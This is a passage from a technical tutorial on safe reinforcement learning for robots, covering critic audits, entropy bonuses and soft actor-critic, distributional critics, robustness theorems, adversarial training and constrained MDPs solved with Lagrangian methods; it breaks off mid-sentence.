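An engineer with a simulator can adapt the audit to another system:

1. Select states where the cautious rule and the mean prefer different actions, and add a random sample of other states. The random sample is needed to find dangers that the critic failed to predict.
2. Save the complete simulator several times for each observation. If the average return differs between copies, the observation leaves out something that matters.
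3. Restart each copy with a new random seed, force the action, and then follow the policy exactly as it will run in use, including any cautious rule.
4. Work out how much two samples of returns from the same action differ by chance, and require a larger difference before accepting that a risk is real.
5. Compare the size of the predicted and measured risk, using the same measure that the robot uses to choose its actions.

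The third and fourth steps guard against errors that spoiled earlier versions of Prasad's audit. An ordinary copy of a simulator includes its random number generator, so every restart replays the same future. Two thousand episodes then contain no more information than one, and random outcomes look certain. Prasad made this mistake in the first audit and concluded that all the predicted risk was false. The lack of variation in a game with random events revealed the error.

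The second audit made the opposite error. The measured excess is almost never zero, even when both samples come from the same distribution. In one Breakout state, with 200 episodes per sample, it averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in one comparison out of 20. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, the audit counted two thirds of the predictions as confirmed, but all of these confirmations were due to noise. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so using 2,000 episodes instead of 200 reduces it to about a third.

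A physical robot can't return to an earlier state thousands of times, so the procedure tests the critic only against the simulator. If the simulator leaves out wet floors, a critic trained in it can pass every test and still underestimate collisions on route A.

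## Adding an entropy bonus to the objective

Distributional methods change what the critic learns. An entropy bonus changes the objective itself, by paying the policy to keep its choices random. The entropy of a policy in state s measures how unpredictable its next action is:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ over actions a of π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

A robot that always takes the same route has an entropy of 0. One that takes each of two routes half the time has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, which is the maximum for two actions. Leaving out discounting, training now maximises

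E[ Σ over steps t of ( rₜ + α · H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The temperature α is the amount of reward that one unit of entropy is worth.

### The soft Bellman equation

For a single choice between actions with mean returns Q(a), the best policy follows from two definitions:

V = α · log Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

p*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q/α) = exp((Q(a) − V)/α)

Rearranging the second gives Q(a) = V + α log p*(a). If we substitute this into the objective for any policy π, we get

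Σ π(a) · [Q(a) − α log π(a)] = V − α · KL(π ‖ p*)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore p*, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). The highest score any policy can reach is V, known as the soft value. With n actions, V is at least as high as the best Q(a) and exceeds it by at most α log n.

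The same argument applies at every step of a longer problem and gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′), where V(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The only change from the ordinary equation is that the log-sum-exp replaces the maximum over actions. As α approaches 0, the maximum returns.

For the robot's two routes at temperature 1, the soft value is log(e^6.5 + e^6) = 6.97, the sum of an average return of 6.31 and an entropy bonus of 0.66.

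| Temperature | Runs on route A | Average return without the bonus | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 6.50 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 62% | 6.31 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 51% | 6.26 | 2.6% |

Collisions fall as the temperature rises only because the robot spreads its choices more evenly. No temperature can bring the collision rate below 2.5%, because even a robot that chooses completely at random picks A half of the time.

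The result also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose route A has two equally dangerous lanes, and the designer lists each as a separate action. At temperature 1, the robot then takes route A in 77% of runs, and collisions rise from 3.1% to 3.8%.

### Other ways to make a policy random

Many policy-gradient programs include a small entropy term that looks like the same bonus. In *Bridging the Gap*, for example, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) used PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.005 for most of the robots they trained to walk in simulation. The two objectives are identical for a single choice but differ when there are later choices, because the critic's estimates of future return don't include the small term.

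Suppose one corridor leads to a hall with ten doors and another to a hall with one door, and every door gives a return of 5. With only the policy-gradient term, the critic values both corridors at 5, so the robot has no preference. Under the full objective at temperature 1, the first hall has a soft value of 5 + log 10 = 7.3, so the robot takes the first corridor 91% of the time. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) say in *Soft Actor-Critic* that this preference encourages exploration.

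An even simpler method is to add exploration noise. DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous actions, learns one fixed action for each state and adds random noise to it while collecting data. Its objective does not reward the noise, and engineers usually switch it off after training.

### Soft actor-critic

If the actions are continuous, such as joint angles, a program can't sum exp(Q/α) over all of them, so soft actor-critic (SAC) approximates the best policy with neural networks. The steps below follow the later version of SAC in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which added automatic temperature tuning.

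1. The policy picks an action at random from its distribution. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer that holds up to a million such transitions.
2. The program draws 256 stored transitions. For each next state s′, it samples a new action a′ from the current policy and computes the target y = r + γ · [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)].
3. Gradient descent moves both critics towards y. The values Q₁ and Q₂ in the target come from slow copies of the critics, which move only 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each update.
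4. The policy changes to reduce α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)), averaged over its own sampled actions.
5. The program adjusts the temperature.

Old transitions remain usable because the reward and next state depend only on the environment and the stored action, and the program samples the following action from the current policy. PPO can't reuse old transitions this way, so it discards its data after each round of updates. This is a serious drawback on a real robot, though it matters little in a fast simulator.

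The two critics correct for overestimation, which arises because a policy trained to maximise a critic's estimates tends to choose actions the critic has overvalued. Suppose two actions are equally good and a critic's estimate of each is too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is then too high by 0.5 on average. If two independent critics score each action and the lower score is used, the higher of the two resulting estimates is too low by only 0.125 on average. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a 21-joint simulated humanoid with one critic, but a second critic made learning much faster.

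Taking the lower estimate guards against errors in the critics, but it doesn't make the robot cautious about chance in the environment. Once both critics have correctly learned that route A returns 6.5 on average, the minimum is also 6.5, and the robot still prefers A.

The policy network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the action. The program draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

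u = μ + σε, a = tanh(u)

The tanh function squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Because squashing packs some actions closer together, the log-probability needs a correction:

log π(a|s) = log N(u; μ, σ²) − log(1 − tanh²(u)), summed over the dimensions

Since a is a smooth function of μ and σ, the program can compute how to change the policy directly from the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the action.

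Step 4 minimises the KL divergence between this squashed Gaussian and the ideal policy, which is proportional to exp(Q/α). The fit can be poor. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the ideal policy has a peak on each side, while the Gaussian usually fits only one of them. Haarnoja and colleagues list the ability to keep several near-optimal behaviours as an advantage of the entropy objective, but a squashed Gaussian policy loses much of that ability.

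### Setting the temperature

In standard reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy. With an entropy bonus, this multiplication has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. A robot that took route A 62% of the time at temperature 1 would then take it 99% of the time. Rewards also grow during training as the policy improves, so a temperature that works well at first may not work well later.

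Soft actor-critic's second version therefore asks the designer for a target entropy H̄ and lets training find the temperature:

α ← α − λ · (H − H̄)

Here H is the policy's current average entropy and λ is a step size. The temperature falls when H is above the target and rises when H is below it. It is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that entropy be at least the target. In the example of the robot's two routes, a target of 0.3 gives a temperature of about 0.21, and the robot chooses route A 91% of the time. If an engineer multiplies the rewards by 10, the temperature settles at about 2.1 and the policy stays the same.

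The entropy target applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target to minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for the simulated running robot HalfCheetah. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and −1 per dimension is the entropy of a uniform distribution over 18% of the range from −1 to 1.

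A wrong temperature can be recognised during training. Haarnoja and colleagues varied the reward scale on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, which act like a high temperature, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to use the reward. With large rewards, which act like a low temperature, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck with mediocre behaviour. Plotting entropy beside the return therefore helps to diagnose the problem. A flat return with high entropy suggests that the temperature is too high, and an early plateau with collapsing entropy suggests that it is too low.

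After training, engineers often remove the randomness by always taking the mean action. In the Ant experiment, this generally gave a higher return. The equivalent for the two routes is always taking the most likely one, so the robot trained at temperature 1 would always take A, and its collision rate would rise from 3.1% back to 5%. A safety test therefore has to use the version of the policy that will run.

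### Evidence from 2018 and later

The first soft actor-critic paper compared the algorithm with DDPG, PPO and others on simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. Soft actor-critic did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on Ant or either humanoid task.

In the same paper, five runs of soft actor-critic on the 21-joint humanoid gave similar results despite different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's starting weights and random choices. Five runs of a deterministic variant differed widely. This is a small comparison on one task. The variant also replaced the policy's learned randomness with fixed noise as well as dropping the entropy bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

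Reusing old data clearly helped on physical robots. In the second paper, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours without a simulator. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when given the valve's measured position, whereas PPO took 7.4 hours in earlier work.

Simulators then became much faster, so discarding data became less of a problem. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) calls PPO the de facto standard for training robots in simulation before moving them to hardware, and notes that widely used software often supports only PPO. *QTOP* (2026) also calls it the most common choice, citing its stability.

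Sabatini and colleagues looked for the reasons why soft actor-critic had trailed PPO when thousands of simulated robots run at once. They found three:

- The software often declared a range of actions far wider than the robot needed. A squashed Gaussian stretches to fill the declared range, so the first movements were wild.
- Episodes ended after a fixed time, and the critic treated these timeouts like falls. With γ = 0.97, a robot that earns 1 point per step has about 33 points ahead of it, but a timeout recorded as a fall teaches the critic that nothing follows.
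- On rough ground, information about rewards spread too slowly from one step to the step before.

The revised algorithm takes the action range from each robot's joint limits, reduces the initial standard deviation to 0.15, uses the critic to estimate the value beyond a timeout, and includes the rewards of five steps in each target. In tests on seven legged robots with reward functions designed for PPO, it matched PPO's return on the four-legged robots and exceeded it on the two humanoids.

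It still took more hours to train than PPO, and its results varied more between seeds. That variation is evidence against a general claim that the algorithm is unusually stable, but it doesn't contradict the 2018 result, which compared soft actor-critic with its own deterministic variant. The paper also presents a single configuration for all robots, although its appendix lists a different target entropy for the humanoids. None of the three problems came from the entropy bonus alone, so a comparison of soft actor-critic with PPO is weak evidence about the bonus itself. Sabatini and colleagues consider it an open question when entropy-driven exploration helps and when it hurts.

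### Adding a distributional critic

Soft actor-critic's critics estimate means, but they can learn distributions instead. The random variable they have to learn is the soft return, which *Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios* (2021) defines as

G(s, a) = r₀ + Σ over t ≥ 1 of γᵗ · [rₜ − α log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The mean of the soft return is the soft Q-value. With quantile critics, each target becomes r + γ · (θ′ − α log π(a′|s′)), where θ′ is one of the quantiles for the next state and action. The quantile loss replaces the squared error.

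The return distribution now includes the bonus, so a designer who estimates risk from it can be misled. At the step before the junction, with no reward and no discounting, CVaR at 10% is −14.5 for the ordinary return and −13.7 for the soft return when the temperature is 1. At temperature 10, the figures are −10.9 and −3.9. Most of the apparent safety at the higher temperature comes from the bonus, which does not offset any real damage. To check a numerical limit, an engineer should train a separate critic without the bonus or measure the returns directly.

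Two algorithms are called distributional soft actor-critic, or DSAC. One represents the soft return as a Gaussian and aims mainly to reduce overestimated values. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023) reports that the original version was sometimes unstable and sensitive to reward scale. The revision uses two critics, replaces some random targets with their expected values and scales the critic's gradients by the variance. However, a Gaussian is a poor choice for judging rare accidents. A Gaussian fitted to route A's mean and variance gives a CVaR at 5% of −25, while the true figure is −60.

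Ma, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed the other version, described in *DSAC*, for risk-sensitive control. It learns quantiles of the return, and the policy maximises a risk measure plus the entropy bonus. CVaR at 10% is −25 for route A and 6 for route B, so a robot that uses it as the risk measure practically never takes A at temperature 1. At temperature 10, it takes A in 4% of runs and collides in 0.2%. The entropy bonus therefore adds collisions when the risk measure already favours the safer route.

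Ma and colleagues report better performance than their baselines on both risk-neutral and risk-sensitive control tasks, but each of their training runs produces a policy for only one attitude to risk. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) removes this restriction by training for a wide range of attitudes together, so an operator can change the attitude to risk after training.

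QR-SAC also combines quantiles with soft actor-critic, but it still maximises the average return, as *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty Using* (2021) explains. That paper proposes a conservative variant that scores actions by their lowest quantile.

The best-known use of QR-SAC is Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing program from Sony. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it on 10 to 20 PlayStations, each running up to 20 cars. The reward paid for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing grip. Within a day or two the program was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set, and it kept improving for at least nine more days. In July 2021, it beat a top driver in a time trial on each of three tracks:

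| Track | Human driver's best time (s) | Gran Turismo Sophy (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | 194.888 | 193.080 |

The researchers repeated training with 15 seeds on Lago Maggiore, where the margin was smallest. Every run produced a program faster than the best human, most within 10 days, though the slowest run took 25 days. In a separate comparison with five seeds per version, QR-SAC beat the best human time but ordinary soft actor-critic did not.

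The quantile critic made the car faster, much as distributional critics raised average scores on Atari. It didn't make the car more careful, because the policy used only the mean of the return distribution. The car drove with restraint in traffic because of the reward, in which Wurman and colleagues penalised every collision regardless of fault. When they removed parts of that penalty, it drove notably more aggressively.

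Sony's researchers have kept using QR-SAC in later agents. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an agent that drives from camera images and motion data. Its critic, which is needed only in training, also receives information about the whole scene and learns 32 quantiles. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) reports that updating the policy before the critic at each step made QR-SAC more stable. Sabatini and colleagues, by contrast, avoided distributional critics because they complicate training and can make policy updates noisier, and matched PPO without them.

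## How an entropy bonus changes robustness

A policy trained with an entropy bonus tends to learn several ways of doing a task, so a change that blocks one of them may leave others open. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) developed this intuition into two theorems in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, one about changes in the rewards and the other about changes in the dynamics (the probabilities of the next states). In both, an imaginary opponent sees the policy and then makes the most harmful change it can within a set limit.

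### Changed rewards

Take a single choice at temperature 1. The opponent lowers the reward of each action a by d(a), subject to a budget ε:

log Σ exp(d(a)) ≤ ε

The average loss is Σ π(a) · d(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. The opponent does the most harm by choosing d(a) = ε + log π(a), which takes most from the actions the policy favours. The average loss is then ε − H(π), so the worst-case average reward is

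average reward + H(π) − ε

Apart from the constant ε, this is the entropy-regularised objective, so the policy that maximises it is also the best one against this opponent.

At temperature 1, the robot takes route A in 62% of runs. With ε = 1, the opponent lowers the return of A by 0.53 and that of B by 0.03, so both fall to 5.97. If the robot always took A, the opponent would use its whole budget on A and lower the average return to 5.5.

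This hedge makes sense if either route might get worse. If the designer worries only about wet floors, which make A more dangerous but don't affect B, the robot should simply take B.

### Changed dynamics

The second theorem requires positive rewards, and the policy must train on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about:

r̄ = (1/T) · log r + H(next state given the current state and action)

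Here T is the number of steps. The entropy term favours states from which the next state is already hard to predict, because an opponent has less to exploit there. If the environment is equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can ignore it. Otherwise, computing it requires a model of the dynamics.

The argument has three steps:

1. Write the expected return under the changed dynamics p̃ as an average over episodes from the original dynamics p, weighting each episode by how much more or less likely the change makes it.
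2. Take the logarithm. The log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so each changed transition now appears as an added reward of log p̃ − log p.
3. An opponent who changes the dynamics has become an opponent who changes rewards, so the earlier argument applies. The entropy that offsets the loss is now that of the action and the next state together. The entropy bonus supplies the first part and the pessimistic reward supplies the second.

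The result is a lower bound:

expected return under p̃ ≥ T · exp(J̄ − ε)

J̄ is the entropy-regularised objective with reward r̄ and the original dynamics. The published inequality leaves out ε, apparently by mistake. Suppose a task has ten steps, a reward of 1 at every step and predictable next states, and the policy chooses between two actions at random. Without ε, the formula gives a lower bound of more than 10,000, but the return is 10 under any dynamics, or 17 with the entropy bonus. Including ε corrects the bound without changing which policy maximises it. Eysenbach and Levine are therefore right that training maximises a lower bound on the worst case, but the bound can be very loose.

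The budget also allows an unusual set of changes. At each step, a change uses up the logarithm of p/p̃ summed over all actions and next states. Making a common transition rare therefore uses a lot of the budget, and making it impossible would use an infinite amount, which rules out a new wall across the robot's path. In a worked example with Gaussian noise, the opponent may push the next state sideways if it also increases the noise, but a steady push with the same noise would use an infinite amount. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the ones normally used in robust control, and that policies trained with an entropy bonus may not be robust to those more usual changes.

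The theory doesn't give a simple rule for the temperature either. One result links the size of the budget to the policy's entropy, which suggests that a higher temperature protects against more changes. But an appendix shows that, for a fixed training reward, raising the temperature shrinks the set of reward functions covered.

### Tests on changed tasks

The experiments go beyond what the theorems cover. In one, the researchers trained two versions of a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. Both versions used the same code, but one had a temperature of 0.01 and the other 0.00001, which makes the bonus negligible. The version with the higher temperature used many routes and often got past the obstacle, while the other always used the same route and almost always hit it.

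In another test, the researchers knocked the puck sideways after 20 steps. All versions did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the highest temperature could cope with large displacements.

A third test matched the theory more closely because it searched for the worst change. A robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimisation program moved the hole to wherever the policy did worst. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the program could move the hole only slightly. When the limit was 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy with the entropy bonus still succeeded, and neither succeeded with larger limits.

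Eysenbach and Levine also tested four standard control tasks under the worst reward function their theorem allows. Only soft actor-critic did well, but this is weak evidence because the worst-case reward is the original reward minus log π(a|s), and soft actor-critic is trained to maximise the average of exactly that quantity.

### Noisy observations

A robot's sensors can also be noisier in use than in training. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of such noise on the control of two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. They trained ten PPO policies on exact observations at each of five entropy coefficients, including zero. They then added Gaussian noise to the observations and measured how much the cost rose.

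Increasing the entropy coefficient up to an intermediate value made the policies for both systems less sensitive to noise. Increasing it further continued to improve the Lorenz policies but made the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky policies worse again, especially at the largest coefficient.

The entropy coefficient fell to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies maximised the same ordinary objective for the rest of it. The bonus must therefore have influenced which solution training found. To look for a difference in the networks, the researchers multiplied together the sizes of each network's layer weights. This product limits how sharply the policy's average action can change when the observation changes slightly. It fell and rose with the entropy coefficient much as the sensitivity to noise did. A smoother policy would explain the result, but the evidence is a correlation on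 two systems.

### When the bonus outweighs the task

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) presents a small problem in which the entropy bonus makes the agent choose the wrong state. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1. From the starting state, any negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, earn +1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. A learner without the bonus should go to the good state and earn +1.

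For continuous actions, the soft value uses an integral instead of a sum, V = α · log ∫ exp(Q(a)/α) da. Without discounting, the two states have soft values of

V(good) = α · log(0.2 · e^(1/α) + 1.8 · e^(−20/α)) ≈ 1 + α · log 0.2

V(bad) = α · log(2 · e^(−1/α)) = −1 + α · log 2

At temperature 1, these are −0.61 and −0.31, so the agent prefers the bad state. (With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the values seen from the start are −0.603 and −0.304.) The good state is worth 2 more in reward, but it confines the agent to a tenth of the range, which costs α · log 10 in entropy. The agent prefers the good state only if

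α · log 10 < 2, or α < 0.87

At temperature 1, the exact solution would choose the bad state about 57% of the time. The mean of soft actor-critic's Gaussian policy settled in the middle of the wrong half, and almost every episode ended in the bad state. PPO, trained without an entropy term, learned to go to the good state.

More training wouldn't help, because the bad choice is the correct solution to the entropy-regularised problem. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states of this kind to any decision problem with continuous actions can make the best entropy-regularised policy as bad as the worst possible policy, without changing the best ordinary policy.

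A lower temperature reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. At a temperature of 0.2, the agent would still give up as much as 0.46 in reward to avoid having to be precise. This penalty adds up across the dimensions of the action. If a drone had to keep each of four rotor speeds within a tenth of its range, the lost entropy at the same temperature would be equivalent to losing 1.8 points of reward at every step.

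### Vehicles, drones and a walking robot

Zhang and colleagues then compared soft actor-critic at a temperature of 0.2 with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five seeds each. Soft actor-critic did worse on three that need precise control:

- steering a fast vehicle along a curved track
- flying a quadrotor along a path by setting its four rotor speeds
- walking with a small four-legged robot that has eight joints

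On a simplified quadrotor with fewer controls, soft actor-critic learned quickly. On the realistic one, it always failed.

To find out why, the researchers trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy bonus. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, this plain critic gave high values only to a small region of actions, braking and steering back, which PPO had also learned to do. The soft critic gave higher values to actions that took the vehicle further off course, because the states that followed allowed a more random policy.

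Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on the other three tasks, which were getting around a wall to reach a goal, balancing a two-link arm and making a one-legged robot hop. In the wall task, PPO moved straight towards the goal, which brought an immediate reward, and became stuck in front of the wall as its randomness shrank. Soft actor-critic explored further and found the way around. In the hopping task, the soft critic encouraged a risky forward lean that looked poor at that point in training but later led to higher rewards.

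One attempted fix modifies the algorithm to compare the soft and plain values of several sampled actions at each state. If the two sets differ too much, the algorithm uses the plain values to update the policy. The update then still rewards the policy for being random at the current state, but not for reaching states where it can be random later. In the small problem at temperature 1, this would lead the agent to the good state in about 88% of runs.

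The table shows average returns, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Switching to plain values | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the clearest. On the vehicle, the averages improved but the results overlapped widely. Automatic temperature tuning helped on the vehicle but worsened results on the quadrotor, probably because it sets one temperature for all states, while some states need more precision than others. Zhang and colleagues don't propose the switch as a practical algorithm, because the two critics are hard to compare reliably when actions have many dimensions.

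The switch is better evidence about entropy than the comparison with PPO, which differs from soft actor-critic in many other ways.

### How many actions are acceptable

The number of acceptable actions in the states that matter can explain both sets of results. Many routes take the puck to its goal, so a policy can spread probability over them with little loss of reward and still have alternatives when one route is blocked. Only a few actions keep the fast vehicle on the track, and the bonus rewards it for entering states where precision no longer matters because the episode has already failed.

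A policy trained with an entropy bonus can still act precisely, but it gives up some of the bonus when it does. Eysenbach and Levine used the bonus to train an agent to cross a map with penalised areas near the start. Its policy was almost deterministic while passing these areas, because the penalty for entering them outweighed the bonus, and became more random afterwards. It often got around a new obstacle in the second half of the map. An ordinary policy with constant noise added also got around the obstacle, but the noise sent it into the penalised areas.

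A designer can roughly check in advance whether the temperature α is too high. If only a fraction f of the action range is acceptable, each step that requires such precision reduces the entropy bonus by about α · log(1/f). The temperature is too high if the total reduction exceeds the reward at stake.

The entropy bonus depends on the number of acceptable actions and hardly at all on how bad the others are, which matters for safety. In the small problem, changing the penalty for a wrong action in the good state from −20 to −2,000 leaves the soft values almost unchanged. The agent's choice of the bad state is also not a response to the risk that a slight shift in the acceptable range could turn +1 into −20, because it would make the same choice if the shift were impossible. If the chance of such a shift were above 9.5%, the bad state would have the higher average return. A risk measure such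 as CVaR would respond to both the probability and the size of the loss.

### Removing the randomness at deployment

Engineers often take the mean action after training, which helps where precision matters. In the good state of the small problem, soft actor-critic learned a narrow distribution whose samples miss the acceptable range about once in 1,600 tries, losing 21 points each time, while the mean action never misses.

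However, the robustness theorems apply to the random policy. If the puck-pushing arm took only its mean action, it would follow one route, and an obstacle on that route would stop it every time. A random policy might succeed on the next attempt. This is an advantage only when a failed attempt does no damage, and a robot that collides with a person usually does damage.

Removing the randomness also can't correct what the critic learned. In the small problem, the mean action at the start is in the wrong half of the range, so the deterministic version would go to the bad state every time. But if the bonus has made the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, as it may have done on the chaotic systems, the deterministic version could keep that benefit. A robustness result for one version therefore may not hold for the other.

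### Training against an explicit adversary

Another approach trains a second policy, the adversary, to disturb the first. The adversary might push the robot or alter its actions, and it receives the negative of the robot's reward. Eysenbach and Levine compared soft actor-critic with two such methods on simulated robots whose masses differed between training and testing. With a high temperature, soft actor-critic did at least as well as the adversarial methods and was much simpler to run.

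The advantage of an explicit adversary is that the designer chooses the disturbances. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, start from the observation that entropy-regularised policies are themselves sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. They keep the entropy bonus but replace the average over next states with the worst average in a set of plausible dynamics:

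Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · min over p in the set of E V(s′)

They prove that repeated updates still converge to a single solution if the set is specified separately for each state and action.

Suppose the designer plans for any collision probability from 5% to 15% on route A. The worst average return for A is −0.5, compared with 6 for B, so at temperature 1 the robot takes A in 0.15% of runs. The table compares this robot with one that has only the entropy bonus.

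| Training at temperature 1 | Average return, dry floor | Average return, wet floor | Runs with a collision, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus only | 6.3 | 2.0 | 9.3% |
| Entropy bonus and worst-case set | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.02% |

Although the second robot scores 0.3 points lower on dry floors, it is almost completely protected on wet ones. But the designer had to know that the collision rate might change and by how much.

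In larger problems, the program has to learn the adversary too, which can make training unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with adding an adversary to soft actor-critic. A strong adversary repeatedly pushes the robot into positions it can't recover from, so it gets little practice at the task. The disturbances also make the two critics give different value estimates, and because training uses the lower one, the learned values become too low.

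Their remedy reduces the adversary's reward when the robot is already in danger, for example when its torso is close to the ground, and adds a penalty for large disagreements between the critics. On a simulated running task with five seeds, easing the attacks in dangerous states gave higher and more consistent returns than leaving the adversary's reward unadjusted for danger. Intensifying the attacks in those states made training much less stable. However, a robot trained against the gentler adversary may get less practice at recovering from pushes when it is already falling.

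## Limiting the expected cost

An entropy bonus, a cautious risk measure and a training adversary can all reduce collisions, but an operator can't use any of them to specify how many collisions are acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process makes that possible. It adds a separate cost signal, for example 1 for each collision, and a cost limit d. If J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

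maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### A limit or a penalty

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent collides. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that no formula gives the right penalty for a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. An operator who will accept 0.02 collisions per run can set that number as the limit before training. To find the equivalent penalty, the operator would need to know that route A returns half a point more than route B and ends in a collision in 5% of runs, which training is supposed to discover.

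Ray and his co-authors also reject risk measures applied to the return, because these mix task performance with safety. For example, if a safe arrival on route A returned 100 instead of 10, a robot that ranks routes by CVaR at 10% would switch to A, although A would be no safer than before.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian charges the policy λ for each unit of cost above the limit:

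L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Solving the constrained problem is the same as maximising L against an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, so L equals the return.

Lagrangian methods reverse the order. They fix λ and let the policy respond, which gives the dual function:

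D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step, so any standard algorithm applies. D(λ) is never lower than the best return within the limit, and training minimises D(λ) over λ. If the minimum equals the best return within the limit, there is no duality gap.

Suppose the robot takes route A in a share p of its runs and the limit is 0.02 expected collisions per run. The return is 6 + 0.5p and the cost is 0.05p, so the best allowed policy takes A 40% of the time and returns 6.2. The Lagrangian is

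L = 6 + 0.5p − λ · (0.05p − 0.02)

- If λ is below 10, the best response is always A, and D(λ) = 6.5 − 0.03λ.
- If λ is above 10, the best response is always B, and D(λ) = 6 + 0.02λ.

The minimum is 6.2, at λ = 10, so there is no duality gap. The multiplier also gives the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is relaxed. Allowing 0.01 more collisions per run would raise the best return by 0.1.

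### When there is no duality gap

Standard duality theorems require a convex problem, and a constrained decision process is not convex in the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. Paternain and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies. The gap is zero because the set of achievable returns and costs is convex, even though the problem isn't. An operator can mix any two policies by tossing a weighted coin before each episode, and on a graph of return against cost, the mixture lies on the straight line between them.

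The result depends on such mixtures. If the robot had to take the same route every time, the best allowed policy would be to always take B, with a return of 6. The minimum of D(λ) would still be 6.2, leaving a gap of 0.2. The 2019 paper shows that the gap is approximately zero for neural networks that are flexible enough, but includes a warning that this doesn't make every problem solvable in practice.

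A duality gap can also appear when the limit must hold under the worst dynamics in a set of models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive but disappears when the set contains only one model.

The multiplier stays finite if some policy beats the limit by a margin θ, a requirement called Slater's condition. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, give the bound

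best λ ≤ (best return within the limit − return of the safer policy) / θ

Always taking route B keeps the expected cost 0.02 below the limit, so the bound on the multiplier is (6.2 − 6) / 0.02 = 10, which equals the actual multiplier in this example. A smaller margin may require a larger multiplier.

### Why the policies alternate

Training doesn't know the right multiplier in advance, so it adjusts λ after measuring the cost:

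λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d))

The step size η controls how quickly the price changes. Suppose η is 100 and the robot fully learns its best response before each adjustment. Training can then enter this cycle:

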